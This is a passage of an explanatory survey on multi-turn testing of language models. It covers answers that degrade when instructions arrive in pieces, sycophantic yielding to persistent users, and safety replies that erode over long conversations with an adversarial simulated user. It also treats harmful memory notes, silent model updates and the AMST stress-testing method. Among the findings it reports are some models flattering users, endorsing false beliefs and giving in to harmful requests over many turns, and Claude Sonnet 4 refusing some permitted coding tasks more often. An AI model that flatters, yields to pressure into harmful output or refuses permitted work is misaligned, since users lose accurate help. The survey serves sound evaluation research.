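But condensed prompts come from past conversations, usually successful ones. Testers would have to keep holding new conversations to find new attacks, especially after a model has changed. Pasted conversations, like any fixed history, may also contain replies that the tested model would not have given. A conversation in which the assistant gradually gives way would be a poor guide to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which usually became more cautious in Sheoran and Hao's tests.

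Live conversations are also needed to measure how much an attacker gains by reacting to the model's replies, such as the 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini, and how early a model responds to where a conversation is heading. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did. An early question about the user's purpose can change what the user writes next.

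## Repeated conditioning on the model's own earlier answers

A conversation can also go wrong when the user has no harmful aim. Suppose a user asks a model how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. The user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, then that he needs 60, and the model answers "three hours". The user then mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Jay therefore gains only 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours. But the context now contains the model's earlier answer and the working behind it, and nothing there marks that answer as a premature guess.

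The model might correct itself, but it might also patch the old calculation or treat an assumption from its first attempt as something the user said. If it had asked a question instead of guessing, it would have no faulty attempt to build on. Prepared histories like DecodingTrust's can't show how often a model's own mistakes lead to later ones, so the tester has to let the model write its own replies.

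### One instruction in several pieces

The snowball problem is one of about 600 single-turn benchmark instructions that Laban and Hayashi (2025) split into pieces for *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. The first piece states the overall aim, and each of the others adds one detail. Together they contain the same information as the original instruction. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers reviewed and edited them by hand.

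A simulated user (GPT-4o-mini) then revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best and rewording it to sound natural. The tested model was not told that more details were coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school math problems, describing tables, and summarizing about 20 documents with citations. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran every instruction ten times in each format, for more than 200,000 conversations.

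On average, models' scores fell 39% in relative terms when the instruction arrived in pieces rather than whole. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 out of 100 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones.

Details lost or garbled in splitting the instructions can't explain much of the drop. Laban and Hayashi put all the pieces into one prompt as a bulleted list, with the same details as the conversation and nearly the same wording, and models scored about 95% as well as on the original instructions. That figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers had discarded instructions on which the one-prompt version scored less than 80% as well as the original. In the conversation, unlike the list, the model had to reply before it knew everything, and its replies stayed in the context.

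Having more turns can't explain the drop either, because each attempt at an answer was another chance to succeed.

Two smaller experiments show when the problem appears. In one, 31 instructions were split into anywhere from two to eight pieces, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even with two. In the other, both models translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither lost accuracy. New sentences didn't change the earlier translation, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

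### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and Hayashi divided the drop into two parts. If $S$ is the set of scores from ten runs of the same instruction, and $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are its 90th and 10th percentiles, then

$$\text{aptitude}=P_{90}(S),\qquad \text{unreliability}=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between good and bad runs. Moving from complete instructions to conversations lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. In conversations, the best and worst runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

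This division is easy to over-interpret because, on four of the six tasks, a run scores either 0 or 100. A model that solves a problem in six runs out of ten therefore has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, while one that solves it every time has the same aptitude and an unreliability of zero. Any fall from near-certain to middling success will count as lost reliability. The result does show that models could still solve most of the problems in some conversations, but a user who has only one conversation may not get a correct answer.

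Lowering the temperature didn't eliminate unreliability in conversations. With complete instructions, going from a temperature of 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8, but in conversations it was still 29.7 with both the model and the simulated user at 0. Models aren't perfectly deterministic even at that setting, and Laban and Hayashi suggest that a difference of one token in an early reply can grow as later replies build on it. A single-pass test can't show this effect because it has no later replies.

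### How much of the drop comes from the model's own words

Several patterns in the conversations suggest that answering early hurt performance. On the Python and math tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Answers also tended to grow with each attempt, as if the model were adding to its old solution instead of starting again. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions. These are only correlations, and the conversations in which a model waited may have differed in other ways.

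An experiment with repeated information gives better evidence. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one prompt | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One new piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One new piece per turn, then a final message repeating everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

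In the last row, the final message contains everything in the one-prompt version, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than on that version, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. The earlier conversation must therefore have lowered the scores, but it included the user's messages as well as the model's replies.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They repeated the experiment with five models, then replayed 2,973 of the conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" before the model wrote a new final answer. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shorter history doesn't seem to be the reason. In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original reply gave almost the same gain as using it once (0.068 against 0.069).

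Removing the replies recovered only about a seventh of the original drop, which averaged about 0.19 across the five models. The replies may have done more harm than this suggests, because removing them also took away useful work, and some of the user's messages would have made less sense without the questions they answered. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures.

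The average also combines very different results across tasks and models. Removing the earlier replies raised scores on the tool-calling task by 0.223 but lowered scores on Python functions by 0.133. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 without its earlier replies, while the other four models did better.

Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time, letting the model rewrite everything after it. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. That figure probably overstates how decisive single replies are, because each conversation got about six tries and the outcomes were noisy. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. A typical replacement changed nothing, and recent replies were not much more or less likely to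 matter than earlier ones.

### Newer models

GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the newest models in that study, still lost 0.137 and 0.164 points when instructions arrived in pieces, though this was less than the 0.193 GPT-4o lost. Grok 4.5 had the best score on complete instructions and Luna had the smallest drop, so a single-pass ranking would have put the less robust model first.

Similar drops appear on other tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used questions that require combining several facts, and found a drop whether or not the model could look up documents. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points higher than a Gemma model on complete questions but about the same in conversation. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. That comparison is more realistic but reveals less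 about the cause, because the later questions are different and may be harder.

### Giving way to a user who disagrees

A user who is sincerely wrong can also lead a model away from a good answer. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models over five turns with 500 opening prompts. In some conversations the model had to defend an assigned side in a debate, and in others resist a stereotype or false belief hidden in the user's question. GPT-4o judged every reply.

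Their main measure is Turn of Flip, which *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) defines as the number of replies a model gives before it first abandons the expected position. Its maximum is five. A second measure, Number of Flip, counts how often the model changes sides.

In the debates, o3-mini averaged 4.97, so it almost never changed sides. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.83 and changed sides 2.63 times per conversation. The user sent the same message four times, saying only that they disagreed and asking for the model's thoughts. These messages added no new argument, so Qwen was reacting to the repetition, its own earlier replies, or both.

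The results on stereotypes are less relevant to repeated conditioning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best average, at 2.73, while GPT-4o averaged 1.23, so GPT-4o often failed on its first or second reply, when it had at most one earlier answer to condition on. A single-pass test could have caught many of those failures.

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li and colleagues asked nine models 700 questions each and challenged only the correct answers, which excluded failures on the first reply. The table shows how many of these answers each model later abandoned, and how often it then returned to the right answer and kept it. The last column is the position-weighted score, which penalizes early mistakes most.

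| Model | Correct first answers | Later abandoned | Abandoned, then restored for good | Position-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 30 (5%) | 15 | 1.795 |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 (6%) | 24 | 1.780 |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 39 (7%) | 17 | 1.772 |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 76 (13%) | 45 | 1.766 |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 92 (14%) | 72 | 1.797 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 103 (16%) | 74 | 1.755 |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 128 (20%) | 66 | 1.746 |
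| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 (40%) | 121 | 1.727 |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 (52%) | 175 | 1.675 |

GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.1 and Grok-3 gave way least often. Claude 4.5 gave the most correct first answers, so a test of first answers alone would have ranked it top, but it also abandoned its correct answers most often. Of the nine models, all but Claude 4.5 had a significantly higher position-weighted score than GPT-4o, which scored 1.693. Grok-4.1 had the highest weighted score even though it gave way almost three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, possibly because the score puts the most weight on the first answer.

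Suggesting a particular wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model, while claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective.

Both studies scripted the user's messages. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user read each reply and argued back for up to 25 turns. The user either sincerely believed something false or took a stereotype for granted. The table shows the percentage of 100 conversations of each kind in which the model had endorsed the user's claim by turn 5 and by turn 25. The figures for false beliefs include two to eight conversations per model in which the first reply already lacked the correct fact.

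| Model | False belief, turn 5 | False belief, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, and these totals clearly support that. But the totals don't show that resistance wears down. Of the 58 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 5 was still resisting a false belief after turn 5, it gave way in 20 during the next five turns. Of the 28 in which it was still resisting after turn 20, it gave way in only two. Some false beliefs were probably much easier to resist than others, and those were the ones left at the end.

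DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way on 50% of false beliefs within five turns when the user was adaptive, but on only 20% when the user followed the fixed scripts that Hong and colleagues had written.

Tang and colleagues found that a weakened reply did not reliably predict a later collapse, as it should if early concessions were the main cause of later ones. The more resistant models often returned to the correct position after a partial concession. The researchers also read the reasoning that some models produce before replying. In most of the collapses they could check, the reasoning still contained the correct fact after the earlier concessions, even though the reply endorsed the false one. The user's persistence may have mattered more in these conversations than the model's own words.

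### Real conversations that began well

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. Its benchmark tests whether models follow a code for social behavior. Among other things, a model should not flatter users, claim human experiences, or try to prolong a conversation for its own sake.

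Most of the benchmark consists of opening messages, but one part tests replies later in a conversation. Huang and colleagues searched 55,207 conversations of two to five turns for cases in which ChatGPT's first reply followed the code and a later one broke it, and kept 229. Sixteen models then replied to each user message in turn, with the original conversation up to that point as context.

Grok-4.7 did best, breaking at least one relevant rule in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of the benchmark's opening messages. Claude Opus 4.6 broke at least one in 91% of the conversations, up from 62% of the opening messages. Model rankings on the two parts had a correlation of 0.73, so a model's rank on the opening messages predicted its rank in the conversations fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, falling from sixth to 14th.

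These 229 conversations show that a model can give an acceptable first reply and then a bad one in ordinary use, and evaluators can use them to compare models on messages that real people wrote. They don't show how often a bad reply follows an acceptable one, because the researchers chose conversations that contained a failure. The higher failure rates also don't show that conversation makes models worse, because the user's messages were different and each model had two or more replies in which to break a rule.

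The test doesn't repeatedly condition a model on its own answers either, because ChatGPT wrote all the earlier replies, a limitation Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A tested model could break a rule in its first reply and then receive, as its own history, a ChatGPT reply that followed the rule.

A smaller experiment let three older models continue from their own first replies. Each model had 90 conversations with a simulated user, lasting three more turns. When the first reply broke a rule, the model broke the same rule again 82% of the time, compared with 46% when the first reply was clean. An early violation predicts later ones, but it may not cause them. For example, a lonely user's message might lead a model to flatter at every turn, whatever it said first. If each violation made the next more likely, we might also expect the rate to climb after a bad first reply, but it stayed between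 67% and 69% at each later turn.

### Correction and recovery

Earlier replies also help because they hold half-finished programs, definitions and decisions that the user has accepted. A request such as "make the second one shorter" is meaningless without them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that a model's earlier replies can be unnecessary or harmful, but Python scores fell when Li and colleagues blanked out all of them.

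Users can also correct a model. The simulated user in Laban and Hayashi's experiment only supplied new details, while a real person might well point out a wrong answer. The closest thing to a correction in their study was the simulated user's final message repeating everything, which recovered about half of what the two models had lost. But real users forget details and give up, which the simulated user never did, so Laban and Hayashi think their results underestimate the problem.

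Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticize Hong and colleagues' test for treating every change of mind as a failure, which would penalize a model for accepting a valid correction. Their own benchmark has one rule against yielding to mere insistence and another against ignoring new evidence. If a user believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, the model should not agree just because the user is upset, but it should agree if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it.

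Models sometimes recover without being given any evidence. The nine reasoning models abandoned a correct answer in 1,108 conversations, and in 609 of these (55%) the model later returned to that answer and kept it. These recoveries may not reflect better judgment. Once a model has switched to a wrong answer, "Are you sure?" and "Think again" push it away from that answer, so the same tendency to yield to pushback that made it abandon the correct answer could also bring it back.

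Developers can try to prevent the early mistake. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) proposes training a model with rewards for correct answers and for holding back when it can't yet answer. Changing the system prompt has had mixed results. When Hong and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to reason as a third person called Andrew, its average in debates rose from 0.83 to 4.02 turns, but its average on false beliefs fell slightly.

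Laban and Hayashi recommend that users ask the model to gather all the requirements into one message, then paste that message into a new conversation. Their one-prompt results suggest that this should work well. The user should read the message first, though, because the model may have included its own wrong guesses among the requirements.

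## Temporal vulnerability in long conversations, stored memory and model updates

Few of the conversations described so far went beyond ten turns. But some people talk to a chatbot for hours, return the next day to find it has stored notes about them, and keep using it after its developer has changed the model. The chatbot's behavior can shift at any of these stages. A test that sends separate prompts to one version of a model, with no stored notes, can't detect these shifts.

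### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis ran much longer conversations with three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, either for specialized medical advice, such as medication doses, or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the tested model played a user who kept pursuing the request, so neither side had the more capable model. Llama Guard 4 labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

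The paper measures conversation length by depth, which counts messages from both sides. The opening request is depth 0, the first reply is depth 1, and the user's next message is depth 2. Depth 11 is therefore the sixth reply, and depth 101 is the 51st.

For the short conversations, each side wrote two alternative messages at every step, so a single request branched into 2,048 conversations by depth 11. Salmani and Lewis generated ten such trees for each model and request. Branching to depth 101 would take more than $10^{30}$ conversations, so they sampled 2,500 unbranched long conversations per model and request. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard labeled safe.

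| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the six rows, the share of safe replies fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply, roughly nine points per reply, and then to about 30% by the 51st, less than half a point per reply. A six-turn test would have shown most of the decline, but it would have made Gemma look more than twice as safe on the medical request as it was at the end.

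These failure rates count all conversations at each reply, including those in which the model has already given in. If a model that gave in once never refused again, safe replies would therefore become rarer even at a constant risk. Gemma's early results on the medical request fit this explanation. With a 15% chance of giving in at each reply and no recovery, 38% of conversations would still be safe at the sixth reply ($0.85^6$), the same share that Salmani and Lewis observed.

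A constant failure rate doesn't fit the four rows that start at 100%. Each tree begins with two replies, so each row's first figure rests on only 20 replies, but all 80 replies across the four rows were safe, which suggests an average failure rate below about 4%. At a constant 4% per turn, at least 78% of replies would be safe at the sixth turn, but the average for these four rows was 53%. The risk must therefore have risen during at least some of these conversations.

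### Did the history cause the decline?

Salmani and Lewis also used Llama Guard to label the simulated user's messages. It labeled many early messages unsafe. Later messages were generally safer, and after depth 30 or 40 the share labeled safe stayed near or above half for much of the conversation, but the model's replies kept getting worse. If each reply depended only on the message just before it, the replies should have improved too, so Salmani and Lewis conclude that the earlier conversation probably matters.

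That seems right, but it leaves open how the history matters. A classifier may label a message such as "Go on, and include the amounts" safe because its words are harmless, yet the message can be a request for dangerous content. The model might use the history only to work out what "the amounts" refers to. Or its own earlier concessions might make another one more likely, which would be repeated conditioning. Salmani and Lewis didn't replace the earlier replies with refusals, which could have separated the two explanations, and they say they haven't shown that conversation length alone is the cause.

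The labels are another weak point. Every figure depends on one classifier, and Salmani and Lewis warn that when a judge model reads the whole conversation, the increasingly hostile context may affect its verdict. Medical advice is also hard to label, since the same facts about a drug can be helpful or dangerous. The study, which Salmani and Lewis call a proof of concept, used only two requests, so it can show that a large decline is possible but not how common it is.

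### Longer conversations about code

Testers can evaluate computer code without a judge model by running the finished program. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) rewrote single-prompt programming tasks as sets of three instructions leading to the same final program. A program passed if it worked correctly and resisted a set of attacks.

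A preliminary experiment on 50 tasks spread the instructions over up to ten turns. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed.

| Model | One prompt | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns | 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 54 | 48 | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44 | 36 | 36 | 34 | 32 |

Each task is worth two percentage points, so o4-mini's drop from 54 to 38 is a difference of eight programs. Between three turns and ten, the other two models lost only two programs each. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since o4-mini scored 48% on these 50 tasks with three turns but 38.7% on the full set of several hundred from the same source. The evidence is therefore strong that three turns are worse than one, but weak that performance declines further up to ten turns.

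Rawal and colleagues also tested whether the longer context caused the drop. On the full set, o4-mini scored 56.8% with one prompt and 58.0% when two unrelated programming requests came first, so the extra text and later position did not lower its score. With all three related instructions in one prompt, it scored 51.8%. Its score fell much further, to 38.7%, when it had to write code after each instruction. Building on its own earlier code seems to have caused most of the drop, as in Laban and Hayashi's experiment with instructions split into pieces. But a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, lost about six points after the unrelated requests, so position can matter for some models.

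Longer conversations can make a model too cautious as well. Claude Sonnet 4 refused none of the tasks when they were given as single prompts, but refused 2.7% when they were spread over several turns. In one case it wrote a safe calculator function, then declined to extend it, although it could handle the equivalent request in one prompt.

### What OpenAI reported about ChatGPT

After reports of people using ChatGPT during acute mental health crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

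OpenAI can observe far more long conversations than any outside researcher, so this is important evidence that the problem occurs in real use. But the company gave no failure rates or conversation lengths. It later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

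OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes. In internal tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. The announcement doesn't give the rates before and after, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

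The same update addressed risks that emerge over several conversations. A question that seems ordinary today may be worrying if the user talked about hurting someone yesterday. OpenAI had a model write "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In tests across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. However, stored notes can also preserve a user's mistakes.

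### Notes that outlast the conversation

Assistants with memory usually extract short notes from a conversation, store them, and add some of them to the context of later conversations. The notes may leave out something important.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked the model a related question. For questions the model had answered correctly without context, they measured how often it switched to the answer that matched the misconception. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 with the full conversation in its context and with only the notes from three commercial memory systems.

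| Context | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The notes were much shorter than the conversation but did more harm on the moral questions. Bensal and colleagues think this is because the memory systems tend to record what the user believes and discard the assistant's objections. When the assistant criticized the user's view instead of supporting it, the average rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 41.0% to 12.8% without worsening its recall of facts.

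An assistant's earlier replies can therefore protect it from a user's mistake, though in some of the split-instruction experiments they spread the model's own mistakes. The conversations were artificial, and the effect on science and medical questions was small. Still, a safety test that supplies the full chat history could badly underestimate sycophancy in a product that stores only notes.

Some personal agents decide what to save to memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in two software frameworks for such agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In one example, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and praises a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saves this as a preference. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent writes one that tells them to catalog and keep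 everything.

Each test began with a five-turn chat. The agent then answered three neutral questions in a new session, where it could see its notes but not the first chat. Its answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when it had saved the claim, and in 35.6% when it hadn't. In 38.8% of the runs, the agent had written the claim down with more authority than the user gave it, for example by recording an opinion as a fact.

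Because the agents chose what to save, some of this gap may come from claims that were easier to accept. But comparing runs of the same task still showed a gap of 28.4 points. Mao and colleagues also gave one model, MiniMax-M3, a strong instruction not to save the claim. In Hermes-Agent, the share of runs with a saved claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the failure rate fell six points, from 35.3% to 29.3%. If a saved note adds about 30 points, preventing notes in 8.6% of runs should lower the failure rate by less than three points, so the instruction probably also made the agent more skeptical of the claim.

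Newer models failed much less often. The failure rate in Hermes-Agent fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But among the newest models in the four families with successive generations, the rate was still 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without one. The framework also made a large difference. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs with Hermes-Agent and 20.7% with OpenClaw, so a single score for the model would not describe both products.

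A single-pass benchmark can test part of this by including stored notes in its prompts. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way. The median failure rate was 53% on items where an irrelevant note could distort the answer, and about 98% on items where a note could encourage sycophancy. The researchers searched for notes and questions that made models fail, and counted an item as failed if any of three replies was bad, so these rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

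They then put 150 of the questions at the end of longer conversations, and the failure rates were close to those for single prompts. So a single-pass test may measure the effect of an existing harmful note quite well. But it can't measure how often an assistant would write such a note, a rate that ranged from about 10% to 73% of runs in the agent study.

In *PersistBench*, a strict filter that admitted only notes very similar to the question reduced average sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures to use a helpful note from 20% to 97%.

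### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a brief lapse could affect many people.

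OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company launched the update anyway. Its automated tests of behavior generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who chatted with the model thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users seeking help to cause harm, and none of the tests it used to approve launches specifically measured sycophancy.

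This is limited evidence for multi-turn testing. A single-pass test for sycophancy might well have caught the problem if OpenAI had run one. But the only people who noticed anything before launch had been interacting with the model directly. OpenAI also thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that each looked beneficial separately, in which case testing each change alone would not have been enough.

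OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name. It didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Anyone who had tested "GPT-4o" in March could easily have assumed the results still applied.

### Names that stay the same while models change

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), working outside the company, found a similar problem in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They ran 20-turn conversations between ChatGPT and a simulated user who showed signs of mania or explored conspiracy theories, and had people grade ChatGPT's replies. When they retested ChatGPT-5 two months later through the same developer interface, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed.

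The name they used, "gpt-5-chat-latest", is an alias that OpenAI can redirect to a newer version. Results also differed between products. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the developer interface, although OpenAI provides that interface partly so that researchers can study the app's behavior. These results come from only 14 conversations in each condition, and the human graders agreed only moderately.

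A dated version name is safer than an alias, but outsiders still have to trust the company about which model it is running. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently refers to. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the company's safety report. Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, so their results don't show how often models change.

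Even a fixed model can behave differently if the software around it changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a Claude model whose weights, according to Anthropic, stay the same under a given name. Yet during the study, one measure of bias halved while a related measure didn't move, and the model began refusing two questions about veterinary care. The paper points to the systems that route requests, filter unsafe content and choose words, which Anthropic may update separately.

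*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more dramatic but less convincing case. In its tests, a dated version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect across eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight runs in June. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update, but a fault in the test software could also produce exactly zero in every June run.

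### How quickly a score goes out of date

Newer versions of a model can be less safe than older ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive models from four families and found that attack success rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, but fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. The GPT figure combines an 18% rise for attacks that included images with a 4% fall for text-only attacks, so a text-only benchmark would have shown GPT becoming safer.

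Safety can worsen in one model generation and improve in a later one. In *DelusionEval* (2026), delusion-linked behavior was 18.4 percentage points more common with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70% of the relevant cases, compared with 30% for GPT-4o.

Before concluding that a model has changed, an evaluator needs to know how much its results vary when it hasn't. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends comparing two test runs of the same version. An earlier study that Kaplan cites found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. DecodingTrust's scores are for the March versions, so they had begun to go out of date within three months. But in that earlier study, repeating the same questions to the same version changed 2.8%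 of one model's answers and 7.0% of the other's, so a difference of that size between two versions could be noise.

Kaplan then trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful, to see whether tests would detect the change in behavior. The models became more self-interested and more willing to grant harmful requests, but a single score averaged over every type of behavior would not have shown this.

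The result also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering, which users can often control. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice increased. An evaluator who tested it only with reasoning on could have approved a model that would behave badly for anyone who turned reasoning off to save money.

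To determine when a commercial model changed, an evaluator needs saved replies from the earlier version, including a repeat run to measure how much its replies vary by chance. By the time users notice a difference, the company may have withdrawn that version.

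## The method and results of Adversarial Moral Stress Testing

Jamshidi and colleagues designed Adversarial Moral Stress Testing (AMST) to study escalation, repeated conditioning and change over time together. They criticize HELM and DecodingTrust for leaving these out, so AMST's results should show how much a single-pass test misses.

### From a moral question to a stressed conversation

AMST starts with a *base prompt*, a question about a moral dilemma or a safety-sensitive task. It then adds *stressors* of five kinds: time pressure, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception and conflict of interest. (Elsewhere, the paper merges the first two into "psychological pressure" and adds manipulation of reasoning.) Templates control the wording of each stressor.

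Suppose someone asks whether to tell a client about a billing mistake. One stressor might add that the invoice must go out in ten minutes, and another that the user will lose a bonus if the client finds out. If $T_s$ rewrites a prompt to include stressor $s$, the stressed prompt is

$$x'=T_{s_2}(T_{s_1}(x)).$$

The order of the templates can matter because the second changes text that the first has already changed. For example, if a prompt mentions a bonus before it mentions a deadline, the urgency might look like an excuse.

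The model replies, and software turns the reply into a list of numbers called a *risk vector*, which covers toxicity, harmful advice, refusal and reasoning. The next round adds another stressor:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Phi\big(x^{(t)},\,y^{(t)},\,s^{(t)}_{\text{new}}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ combines these into the next prompt.

The paper describes this step in three incompatible ways. The formula above keeps both the earlier prompt and the reply. The pseudocode joins the new stressor to the last reply alone, which drops the original question. The formula for the experiments adds stressors to the previous prompt and leaves out the reply, although the surrounding text mentions the interaction history. If the experiments followed this last formula, the model never received its own answers as input, and AMST didn't test repeated conditioning.

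### What the design adds

AMST's best idea is to let the tester control the pressure. The tester can keep the dilemma fixed, add one stressor at a time, and try the same stressors in a different order.

Jamshidi and colleagues also want evaluators to look at both the mean and the spread of scores, because a good average can hide a few very harmful replies.

The base prompts can come from existing benchmarks, so AMST could extend HELM or DecodingTrust without needing new questions. The paper contrasts the three designs in a table, summarized here.

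| | HELM | DecodingTrust | AMST |
|---|---|---|---|
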